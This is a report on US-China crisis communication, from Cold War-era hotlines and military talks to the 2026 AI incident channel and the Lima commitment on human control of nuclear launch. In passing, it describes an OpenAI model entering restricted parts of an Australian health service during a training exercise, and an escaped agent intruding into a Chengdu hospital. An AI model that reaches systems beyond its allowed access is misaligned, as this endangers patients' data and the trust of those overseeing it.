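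On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Washington said it had been spying, while Beijing said it was a civilian airship blown off course. The Pentagon immediately asked for a secure call between Austin and Wei. China received the request but declined it. A defence ministry spokesman said publicly that by attacking a civilian airship the United States had failed to create a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

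China also missed a chance to notify the United States about the balloon. It entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January, but the Chinese foreign ministry did not express regret or give its explanation until 3 February, after the Pentagon had told the press. Washington would have had more reason to take the same explanation seriously a week earlier, before anyone in the United States had asked for one.

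In June 2023 Austin and Wei's successor, Li Shangfu, both attended a defence conference in Singapore. China refused a formal meeting, though the two men shook hands at dinner. Austin called the refusal unfortunate, as Yamaguchi (2023) reported in *US defense secretary calls China’s refusal to meet unfortunate*. The United States had sanctioned Li in 2018 for buying Russian weapons, and Chinese officials called the sanctions an obstacle that Washington could remove.

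### What resumed after November 2023

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to restore the military contacts. The two countries' top officers spoke by video the following month. In April 2024 the MMCA talks resumed and Austin spoke to another new Chinese defence minister, Dong Jun. *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024) presented their call as one of many such conversations at the time. In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, spoke by video with General Wu Yanan, who led the PLA command responsible for the South China Sea.

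That same month China gave the United States advance notice of a missile test. On 25 September the PLA fired an intercontinental missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific for the first time in more than four decades. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received some warning and called this a step in the right direction. Japan said it had received none. China has had a formal agreement with Russia on notifying missile launches since 2009, so it does not object to such a duty in principle, but it has no such agreement with the United States and its notice there remains voluntary.

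The improvement lasted about a year. In November 2024 Dong declined to meet Austin at a conference in Laos. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, called it the first breakdown since the talks restarted. The Chinese defence ministry blamed American arms sales to Taiwan, and its spokesman said the United States could not harm China's core interests and then expect exchanges with the PLA to carry on as if nothing had happened.

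The MMCA has the best record of any of these arrangements, which is one reason Godek and Elmgren took it as a model for AI talks. Its meetings continued after the 2001 collision and through the trade war of Trump's first term, including one in Qingdao in June 2019. In December 2020 the Chinese delegation failed to appear at a video session. The American command called this a broken commitment, and the PLA said the Americans had tried to impose their own agenda. The two sides met again a year later, and since April 2024 they have met twice a year. The meetings have lasted partly because they deal with small matters, such as how close a fighter flew to a patrol plane, but they have not survived a crisis over Taiwan.

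| Event | Who called | Line | Answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade embassy bombing, May 1999 | Clinton to Jiang | Leaders' link | After about a week | Clinton apologised; Jiang still suspected officials in Washington |
| EP-3 collision, April 2001 | Ambassador Prueher to Chinese officials | Ordinary telephone | A meeting after about 12 hours | China freed the crew after 11 days and a letter of regret |
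| Fear of a US attack, October 2020 | Milley to Li Zuocheng | Military call arranged by staff | Yes | China asked for another call on 31 December |
| After the Capitol riot, January 2021 | Milley to Li, at China's request | Military call arranged by staff | Yes | Milley repeated his assurance |
| Starlink satellites near China's space station, 2021 | Chinese officials, according to Beijing | Email | No, according to Beijing; Washington knew of no attempt | China complained to the United Nations |
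| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Austin and Milley to their counterparts | Requests for military calls | No | Defence ministers met in November; MMCA talks stopped for 20 months |
| Balloon, February 2023 | Austin to Wei Fenghe | Request for a secure call | China refused | Defence ministers next held a substantive talk in April 2024 |
| Missile test, September 2024 | China to the United States | Advance notice | The Pentagon received it | The Pentagon welcomed the notice |

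Most of these rows rely on accounts from American officials, and a list of crises leaves out the ordinary calls that both sides answered, so the rows do not show that China usually ignores calls. But when China believed that the United States had attacked it or challenged its claim to Taiwan, its leaders and generals did not take the first call.

### Why nobody answered

One explanation is that only a few people at the top can make decisions in a crisis. The Communist Party commands the PLA through the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and in an emergency the party's leaders first have to agree on what happened and what China's position is. Until they do, anyone who speaks to a foreigner risks contradicting them. This fits the Hainan case well, because the officials Prueher was calling had only local reports from the navy, which had its own reasons to blame the American pilot.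 It also fits the first days after Belgrade, but it doesn't explain the balloon case, in which somebody had already decided by the time the defence ministry promptly turned Austin down.

China's defence minister deals mainly with foreign militaries and does not command troops, so a call between ministers may connect an American who can order ships to turn around with a Chinese official who can only pass on a message. In 2021 Austin tried to speak instead to Xu Qiliang, a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, who had more power over the PLA. China did not agree, and the party-controlled *Global Times* called the request a breach of protocol because Austin's counterpart was the minister. In UDN's *防台海擦槍走火？*, an unnamed Chinese analyst similarly complains that the working groups are too junior for a crisis over Taiwan, Korea or nuclear weapons. He says the MMCA and similar arrangements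 can handle only tactical incidents, such as a close pass between two aircraft.

Chinese statements suggest that refusal is often deliberate, so giving a duty officer more authority would not solve the whole problem. In August 2022, February 2023 and November 2024, the defence ministry said that American conduct had made the conversation inappropriate. On this view, if China took the call, Washington would conclude that it can sell weapons to Taiwan or shoot down a Chinese craft without disturbing normal relations. Silence has little downside for China, and the other side is sure to notice it. Jiang's willingness to talk to Yeltsin but not Clinton in May 1999 looks like an early example of deliberate refusal.

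Austin answered this argument in his Singapore speech of June 2023, saying that "dialogue is not a reward" but a necessity (Yeo, 2023, *Austin seeks meeting with China, says 'right time to talk is now'*). The two governments disagree about what a crisis line is for. Washington treats it as safety equipment that both sides should maintain however badly they get on, while Beijing treats it as part of the relationship, so the line suffers when the relationship does. A government that takes the Chinese view can usually find a reason not to answer, because a crisis serious enough to need the line will usually also give it something to protest about.

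Chinese officials also argue that safety measures serve the United States more than China. American ships and planes patrol close to the Chinese coast, while Chinese forces seldom do the same off California. An agreement that makes encounters safer makes patrols less risky for Washington and may lead to more of them. People often compare such an agreement to giving a speeding driver a seat belt. When asked in Singapore about dangerous encounters, Li Shangfu said that the way to avoid them was for other countries to keep their warships and aircraft away, and advised them to "mind your own business". In its statement on the MMCA talks of May 2026, quoted in Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to 'avoid miscalculation'* (2026), China praised communication for preventing miscalculation and then condemned "close-in reconnaissance and harassment targeting China".

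The argument is more reasonable than it may sound to an American. Suppose, with invented figures, that the United States flies 1,000 patrols a year and one in 1,000 ends in a collision. An agreement that halved the risk of each flight would reduce collisions unless the number of flights doubled. A government concerned only about collisions would welcome it. But Beijing objects to the patrols themselves, so if the agreement led the United States to fly 1,100 patrols a year, Beijing might consider itself worse off even with fewer collisions.

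Washington replies that the patrols are lawful, take place in international waters and airspace, and will continue in any case. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the whole decade before. China had suspended the safety talks for over half of that time, yet the Americans kept flying, which suggests that danger and silence do not keep their planes away. They might have flown even more with the talks in place, but nobody has shown that. The Pentagon reported fewer risky intercepts after Biden and Xi met in November 2023, which suggests that many of the earlier ones were a matter of policy and that a phone call between officers would not have prevented them.

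These explanations overlap, and different ones probably applied at different times. In 2001 China's leaders may still have been deciding what to say, while in 2023 they were protesting. The patrol argument should matter least for AI incidents, because a runaway agent that breaks into a hospital is of no use to either side, and no American general would want to repeat the incident at lower risk. The problem of authority would remain, because a technical official who receives a warning at night still has to find someone able to act on it. The habit of protest would also remain a problem if the incident happened in the same week as a large arms sale to Taiwan.

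### From Kuala Lumpur to the unfinished memorandum

Contact between the defence ministries picked up again in autumn 2025. Pete Hegseth, Trump's defence secretary, spoke to Dong by video in September and met him in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October. According to TRT World's *US vows to 'stoutly defend' interests as China signals readiness*, Hegseth raised Chinese activity around Taiwan and in the South China Sea, and Dong told him that the United States should "act and speak prudently" on Taiwan. TRT World's *US, China agree to set up military-to-military channels to ease tensions* reported that Hegseth wrote the next day that they had agreed to set up channels between the militaries to "deconflict and de-escalate" problems. The two militaries had already agreed on several such channels, so it was not clear what would be new. Defence policy talks followed in Washington in December.

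In May 2026 Hegseth accompanied Trump to Beijing. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to pursue more exchanges in fields including the military (Xinhua, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. summit and common understandings*). Officers met in Hawaii under the MMCA at the end of May. Around the end of August Paparo met General Yang Zhibin, whose Eastern Theater Command faces Taiwan, at a conference in Canada. Theatre commanders had not spoken for two years before that, even though relations between the presidents had been improving for much of that time.

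During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two countries reached a commitment on military crisis communications. On the 26th, China announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on strengthening crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). The same release announced the AI incident channel. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, first attributes the plan to speed up the military work to both governments, but its details come from the Chinese foreign ministry. The White House list of results did not include the memorandum, as UDN points out, and the Pentagon had not confirmed it by the next day.

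Beijing's one-page announcement also did not settle whether there would be a new hotline, how the two sides would use the existing ones, or which events would trigger consultations, according to UDN, relaying the South China Morning Post. UDN argues that the memorandum's value will depend on whether it names officials with the authority to talk and keeps them talking through political disputes. The earlier arrangements failed on these points. Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Hawaii told the newspaper that the memorandum would not resolve the rivalry, but that contact between commanders could sometimes keep one side from mistaking a routine move for a hostile one.

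US and Chinese officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The Pentagon said, without giving details, that they discussed "additional channels" and ways to communicate quickly in a crisis, according to Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*. The newspaper describes the meeting as the first of a group that grew out of the September summit. The Chinese defence ministry called it the fourth meeting of the Crisis Communication and Prevention Working Group, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Chinese count probably includes the group that met in October 2020, which would mean the two militaries have been discussing crisis communication on and off for six years.

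By mid-November the negotiations had slowed, and this time the hesitation seemed to be American. Sources told the South China Morning Post that the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what the memorandum should cover. One of them said that Beijing appeared keen to finish it, while officials in Washington were divided over how far to cooperate with the PLA, UDN reports. The sources were anonymous and may have favored one side in the dispute. But China's interest weakens the idea that it opposes crisis arrangements in principle. It may want a document that affirms the relationship and still leaves it free to decline a call.

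Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, while officers held the year's second round of MMCA talks in Shanghai. The officers reviewed how crews had followed the rules for encounters and agreed on topics for 2027. At a three-way summit with President Vladimir Putin the same day, Xi called for crisis communication mechanisms. The joint text, Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention a crisis line.

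IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Chief and US Pacific Command Head* (2026) reported that visits to China by Hegseth and Paparo were under discussion in November, although neither government had confirmed them. Paparo would be the first head of his command to go there since 2015. On 3 December, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet for the fourth time that year, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported more frequent meetings between the two militaries, but no signature on the memorandum.

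## The US–China government talks on AI, from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

The AI incident channel came from a series of government meetings on AI that were separate from the military talks. The meetings began in Geneva in May 2024, stopped after one round and restarted in 2026 under different officials. In September 2026 both governments announced that they would create the channel. By early December neither appeared to have said publicly which offices would run it or what kind of incident would warrant a message.

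### One day in Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and the delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. His delegation also included officials from China's science and industry ministries, its economic planning commission and its internet regulator.

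*China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, infers each government's aims from these choices. Beijing put its America desk in charge, which suggests it saw the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had once used climate talks. Washington seemed to want a narrower discussion of safety and misuse, since it sent specialists in technology and security. The inference about China is weaker, because a foreign ministry's America desk would probably run a meeting with Americans whatever the subject.

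The two governments published separate accounts. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Washington said it had raised the misuse of AI, "including by" China, but gave no examples. It also described open communication on AI risks as part of managing competition responsibly. Beijing said it had objected strongly to American restrictions on China's AI industry, which include export controls on advanced chips.

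The two governments also disagreed about who should write the world's rules for AI. China wanted the United Nations to have the central role. The United States did not endorse that, and according to Geopolitechs it preferred to talk about building "consensus" rather than about rules or standards.

These disagreements largely explain why the two governments issued no joint statement. China's main complaint was about export controls, and American officials had said before the meeting that US technology policy was not up for negotiation. A joint statement could have recorded that AI brings benefits and dangers, and perhaps that the two sides would meet again, but not much else. Neither delegation seems to have come intending to draft one. Geopolitechs describes the day as more like setting up the table than trying to produce results.

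### The round that did not follow

In late August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spent two days in Beijing with Wang Yi. According to the Chinese statement on their talks, translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024), they agreed to arrange a video call between theatre commanders and a second round of the AI dialogue. The call took place the following month, but the second round was never held.

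Neither government seems to have explained why there was no second round. The American election was ten weeks away, and any official Washington sent might be out of office by January. Beijing had gained nothing on chips in Geneva and may have seen no reason to hurry. But relations on AI had not broken down. In November, without a second round, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

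The Geneva channel lapsed when Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (July 2026) attributes the lapse mainly to staffing. Diplomats and National Security Council officials had run the talks, while the bodies that know how to test advanced models had no real part in them. When the administration changed, the State Department envoy's position disappeared too.

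Staffing is probably only part of the reason. Senior National Security Council officials usually leave with their president, whatever their AI expertise. Geopolitechs also describes the new administration as lukewarm about safety talks and more interested in chips and computing power. A technical agency might have kept some lower-level contact going, as naval officers did through the MMCA during Trump's first term, but it would have needed permission from above.

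### From the Beijing summit to a bank in Manhattan

The two governments discussed AI again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 14 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two delegations were discussing guardrails for AI. They planned a "protocol" of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). Bessent thought China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead. He also pointed to a sudden jump in ability with Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic.

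The May protocol would have the two governments act together against outsiders. That is easier to agree on than an incident channel, which would require them to tell each other about their own companies' failures. Trump was less committed than Bessent. He told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but it was "a little hard" to propose them while the two countries were competing.

On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, announced that the presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Two months later, Asia Society noted that Washington had still issued no statement. Elmgren and Koh record that Bessent had expected discussions to begin within "four to eight weeks", which would have meant mid-July at the latest.

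Bessent was still preparing for Xi's visit to Washington when he spoke on July 30 with He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier in charge of economic policy. According to TTNews (2026), Bessent pressed China to keep its promises on rare earths (metals that electronics makers need) and to buy American farm goods as promised, while He Lifeng expressed "serious concern" about recent American measures. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who accused China of continuing to "escalate and cause chaos". AI does not seem to have been prominent in the call.

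The Hugging Face break-in in July gave officials a new reason to want incident notices. A new dispute also arose on 8 September, when three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by distillation, which means training one model on the output of another. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

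Bessent and He met on 20 September at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, and Li Chenggang, China's trade negotiator, also attended. The American side proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Bessent presented the idea as a channel for communication, well short of a treaty, and told reporters that more transparency between the two leading AI powers was "very important".

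China's first response was noncommittal. Li said that the talks had been "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. The state news agency Xinhua listed AI-related issues alongside trade and investment without mentioning the proposal. China Daily headlined its report *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), but the summary beneath described the talks as consultations on trade. Yet within a week Beijing had accepted a channel. Either the working teams settled it quickly between the 21st and the 23rd, or China had already decided and was saving the announcement for Xi's visit.

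### What follows from putting AI under the trade talks

China's Ministry of Commerce later said that the AI dialogue belongs to the mechanism for economic and trade consultations, with Bessent and He in charge, and that the two sides had already held the first session, according to Global Times. Most American coverage instead described that meeting as trade talks at which an AI dialogue was proposed.

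Asia Society had argued in July that each government's choice of who would run the dialogue would show how it understood the problem. The State Department's arms control bureau, which deals with escalation and strategic stability, was one natural candidate. The presidents picked their trade negotiators instead, partly because the dialogue had grown out of the trade talks.

The advantage of choosing Bessent and He Lifeng is that both are senior officials who already know each other. In several of the crises since 1999, the Americans could not reach anyone in Beijing with the authority to talk. He Lifeng is a vice premier, and Bessent has Trump's authority to lead the trade negotiations. They have met regularly for about a year and a half, through disputes over tariffs, rare earths and TikTok. A new AI office would take years to develop a similar working relationship, and its staff might not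 be able to get a president's attention at night.

But neither man's staff knows much about runaway software. The Treasury doesn't usually have a large role in American AI policy, and Asia Society expects Bessent's small team to struggle to coordinate all the agencies that will want to be involved. The best American expertise on how advanced models behave is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with companies and has no power to regulate them. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

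In China too, different officials hold the expertise and the authority. Several ministries and security bodies share responsibility for AI policy, and none clearly has the power to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. In the case of the Chengdu hospital, the first Chinese officials to examine the intrusion would probably work for the police or the security services. A warning that reached the vice premier's office could change their conclusions only if someone passed it on to them. The September agreement does not rule out a separate technical office for the channel, supervised by Bessent and He, but nobody has announced one.

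Placing AI under the trade talks also exposes the AI dialogue to trade disputes. When Bessent made his proposal, the tariff truce was due to end on 10 November, but the presidents extended it to 10 January 2027 at their September summit. If the truce collapses, the officials in charge of the AI dialogue will also be running the tariff fight, and either government may cancel a session in protest, as China did with military talks in protest over Taiwan. But trade negotiators are used to meeting while relations are bad, and a deadline gives them a reason to meet.

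Because everything goes through the same two men, each government could also use cooperation on AI safety as leverage in trade talks. Greer said that the AI discussion excluded export controls on chips and the machines that make them, which are the controls Beijing most wants to reopen. China could hold back incident notices to get movement on those controls, and the United States could offer or withdraw safety cooperation to get a deal on soya beans. Neither has visibly done so yet.

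### Two announcements of one agreement

Trump and Xi met in Washington in the last week of September. Late on Friday the 25th, Washington time, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry published its own one-page statement the next day, and the Ministry of Commerce followed with an explanation. As at Geneva, the two governments issued no joint text on AI. In the table, the White House wording comes from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026); the Foreign Ministry wording comes from EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*; and the Ministry of Commerce wording comes from Global Times.

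| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry | Chinese Ministry of Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | An AI dialogue under the trade mechanism |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | In November | Before the end of November |
| Incident channel | Both agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Both will set one up for AI-related incidents | Both agreed to set one up for AI-related incidents |

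The names differ because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks makes the technology sound fake. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministries kept writing "AI". In the technology industry, superintelligence usually means a system that surpasses people in every field, and by common industry estimates no such system exists, as Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* points out. This could matter for the channel, because the American text, read literally, would cover no incidents. Nobody in either government seems to read it that way, but a duty officer responding to a cyberattack on a hospital should not have to decide whether the program responsible counts as superintelligence.

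It is also unclear what kind of talks the two governments promised. The White House promised an "exchange", which the Korea Times took to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen in November. If so, a few minutes of conversation between Trump and Xi would fulfil the promise. China's Ministry of Commerce promised another round of the dialogue that Bessent and He lead, which would require a proper meeting.

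The two governments agree that there should be a channel. They have not published its terms. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted on the day of the announcement that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what kind of notice each side would give. Seven weeks later EconoTimes found much the same gaps. Four things are missing:

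- **A definition of an incident.** In June 2026, during an internal training exercise, an OpenAI model got into parts of an Australian government health statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI reported no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, officials in Washington could not tell from either announcement whether to report it.
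- **The offices in charge.** Bessent and He lead the dialogue, but no statement says whose telephone rings.
- **Deadlines.** There is no date for the channel to open, and no limit on how long a government may wait before it sends a notice.
- **Duties after an alert.** The receiving government might have to acknowledge the message, keep it secret, share what its own investigators know or hold back from retaliating. It might also have to do none of these.

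A crisis line can work without a list of emergencies, as the Washington–Moscow line did, but the AI announcements also leave out the practical details that the 1963 memorandum settled. If the channel is for incident notices, the missing definition matters more, because officials cannot be required to report something that nobody has defined. The Starlink dispute of 2021 arose from a similar gap.

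The day after the White House published its fact sheet, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He said that it was ahead by at least a year and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". He was talking about the race in general, so his remarks do not contradict the agreement, but they suggest that the United States may limit what it shares under it. A warning about an escaped agent is most useful to the other side when it describes how the agent works and what it can do, and a president who wants to protect a lead may prefer to leave out some of that detail.

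### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest official account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times. He expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep human judgement in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

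Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, took Bessent to mean that the dialogue had already begun (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that Bessent said the governments were still establishing the notification channel, which would let either quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. The reference to its own models suggests that the country where a system comes from would send the warning, which in the hospital case means Washington. China's public summary of the agreement did not mention testing before release or the other work that Bessent described.

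A dispute over chips tested the arrangement a little in the days before the Shenzhen summit. On 16 November the Trump administration announced new restrictions to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries, and Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. When Trump and Xi met for an hour on the 19th, Xi still raised AI safety. According to Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he told Trump that the two countries should work together to "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control. The Chinese account of the meeting did not mention the chip restrictions. The new dispute therefore did not lead China to drop the subject of AI safety, at least in public and at a summit it was hosting.

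The meeting produced no published terms for the channel, and the public could learn no more about it in November than in September. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described the two governments as having agreed "in principle to explore" a notification mechanism whose scope and operation were still unclear. In September, the White House had said the two countries agreed "to establish" one. The later wording is weaker, but it is the newspaper's, so it does not prove that either government has backed away.

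Trump told NBC afterwards that he and Xi were both very concerned about "SI" and thought at least minimal safeguards would be good. Asked what those would be, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to a Reuters report carried in Romanian by Realitatea. In Shenzhen he also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, but added that "we have to watch it", as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. Bessent separately announced an understanding about AI in military operations, but it did not appear in any written statement either.

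### Did the November round meet?

The last date that fits all the September wording was 30 November, but no session of the dialogue between Bessent and He seems to have been reported by 4 December. On 17 November EconoTimes wrote that the round was due and that the governments had announced no separate date. Two days later the Chinese Ministry of Commerce publicised a related meeting, the first session of the Board of Trade, a new body for negotiating tariff cuts. Officials had held that session by video on 13 November.

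The comparison suggests that the AI round was either delayed or held without publicity. Bessent travelled to China for the summit and could have briefly discussed AI with He in private. The September session had also taken place within another meeting, on trade, and outsiders learned only later that Beijing counted it as the first round. Alternatively, the White House may regard what Trump and Xi said to each other in Shenzhen as the promised exchange. If so, the two governments formally kept their word but left the technical questions about the channel unresolved.

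Neither government appears to have announced that the channel is working, named the officials who will run it, or reported a test message. The channel might exist in some rudimentary form, since Bessent's office and He's can telephone each other, but they could already do that before September.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in mid-December, at Trump's golf club near Miami, where he and Xi plan to meet again. Published accounts of the plans do not include an AI session or a date for opening the channel. Trade may dominate the meeting, since the truce expires less than a month later. A short announcement naming two contact offices would take very little time and would fill one of the four gaps.

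### Whether trust has to come first

Supporters and sceptics of the September agreement mostly disagree about what should come first. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, called the New York meeting a success because both sides had promised to keep talking. He thinks that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built". In Shenzhen two months later, he recommended that the governments start with easier matters, such as farm trade, to show results and build that trust.

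Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University believes an alert system can come earlier because it only requires the two sides to admit that they are vulnerable to the same things. He told The Straits Times that it would be the first US–China arrangement made specifically for AI crises. If the two sides agree on contacts, categories of incident and emergency procedures, each can find out what happened and what the other intends in the first hours, when a miscalculation is most likely.

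Sun has the better argument about setting up the channel. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline eight months after coming close to nuclear war, and not because they trusted each other. His argument is less convincing about what happens when the first message arrives, because a Chinese official who suspects an attack will not stop suspecting it just because the message is in the right form. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of nonsensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hold back even these.

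Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, agrees that the alert system is an easily achievable confidence-building measure, but wonders whether the governments will use it well. Christopher LaRoche worries that they still haven't agreed on when to send a notice or how to respond to one, according to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Harjani adds that the plan leaves out private companies. He does not expect it to slow them down, because he thinks firms in both countries will keep looking for an advantage.

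Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful, based on the MMCA and similar arrangements. They find that the two governments can keep a dialogue going when it meets regularly, covers a narrow subject and gives both sides something they want. The AI dialogue so far has no regular schedule and covers the "risks and benefits" of the whole technology. Its promised incident channel is much narrower and might outlast the dialogue.

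Asia Society expected in July that anything useful would take at least one to two years, because both governments first have to decide which of their own agencies can test models, set thresholds and speak with authority. That would put a working arrangement between the summer of 2027 and the summer of 2028 at the earliest. The presidents made the announcement sooner than that, in September, but their governments do not seem to have chosen the agencies any faster.

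## The agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launch

Before 2026 the United States and China had made one specific commitment on AI. Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 Asia Society still described this one-sentence commitment as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. In November 2026 Bessent announced a wider understanding about major military operations, but so far the only evidence for it is what he told a television interviewer.

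### The Lima sentence

The two governments issued no joint text in Lima. The White House published its account as *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) the next day and, about three and a half hours later, a spokesperson's summary, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

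| | US readout | Chinese readout | Chinese overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | The presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use" them | The presidents "stressed" the same need | The presidents "affirmed" the same need |
| Military AI | Consider the risks carefully and develop it prudently and responsibly | No mention | Much the same as the US readout |
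| AI in general | Address its risks, improve safety and cooperate | Cooperate and promote AI for good | Much the same as the US readout |

The English wording on nuclear weapons is almost identical in all three, so officials had probably agreed on it beforehand. The sentence does not mention AI. It is connected to AI only by its place in a paragraph about AI and by Jake Sullivan's statement to reporters that it concerned the intersection of AI and nuclear doctrine.

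A year earlier, the South China Morning Post had reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge limits on AI in nuclear command at their meeting in Woodside, near San Francisco. The two leaders agreed only to hold talks. In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, publicly asked China and Russia to match what the United States, Britain and France had already promised. Sullivan gave few details of the negotiations that followed. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," he said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).

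### What the other nuclear powers and China had said before

The Western promises covered more than the Lima sentence, which applies only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain's defence AI strategy of June 2022 committed it to keeping human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI. A month later the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers at least some of the work before the decision, and "executing" covers what happens afterwards. The Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review repeated the commitment that October for decisions by the US president.

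American law protects human control of nuclear launch less firmly than American policy does. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and several House members introduced a bill to ban spending on any system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. The defence act that Biden signed in December 2024, five weeks after the Lima meeting, contains a statement of policy with no penalty attached. Under that statement, AI should not compromise the means of checking that an order is genuine, or the principle that humans must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

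China had promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles. Such a force has little need for an automated system that launches within minutes. But according to the public radio station WUTC (2024), China had made no specific statement about human control before Lima.

At Sullivan's briefing, a reporter noted that China had recently refused to sign a document in Seoul, which he described as ruling out AI in nuclear launches, and asked whether Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan told him to ask the Chinese. The Seoul document covered military AI as a whole, and China may have objected to other parts of it, or to joining a text largely written by American allies. China may have found it easier to accept a sentence agreed between two presidents as equals, though this is a guess.

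### What happens before and after the decision

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between China and the United States. After detection and assessment, a president might have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond. AI could affect several stages of that half hour without making the decision itself.

**Early warning** systems use satellites and radars to detect missile launches, and they have failed before. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alert. Software that recognises launches could make such errors rarer, or it could introduce unfamiliar errors that officers find harder to doubt. Either way, a human would still control the decision to launch,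 so the Lima sentence would not cover such software.

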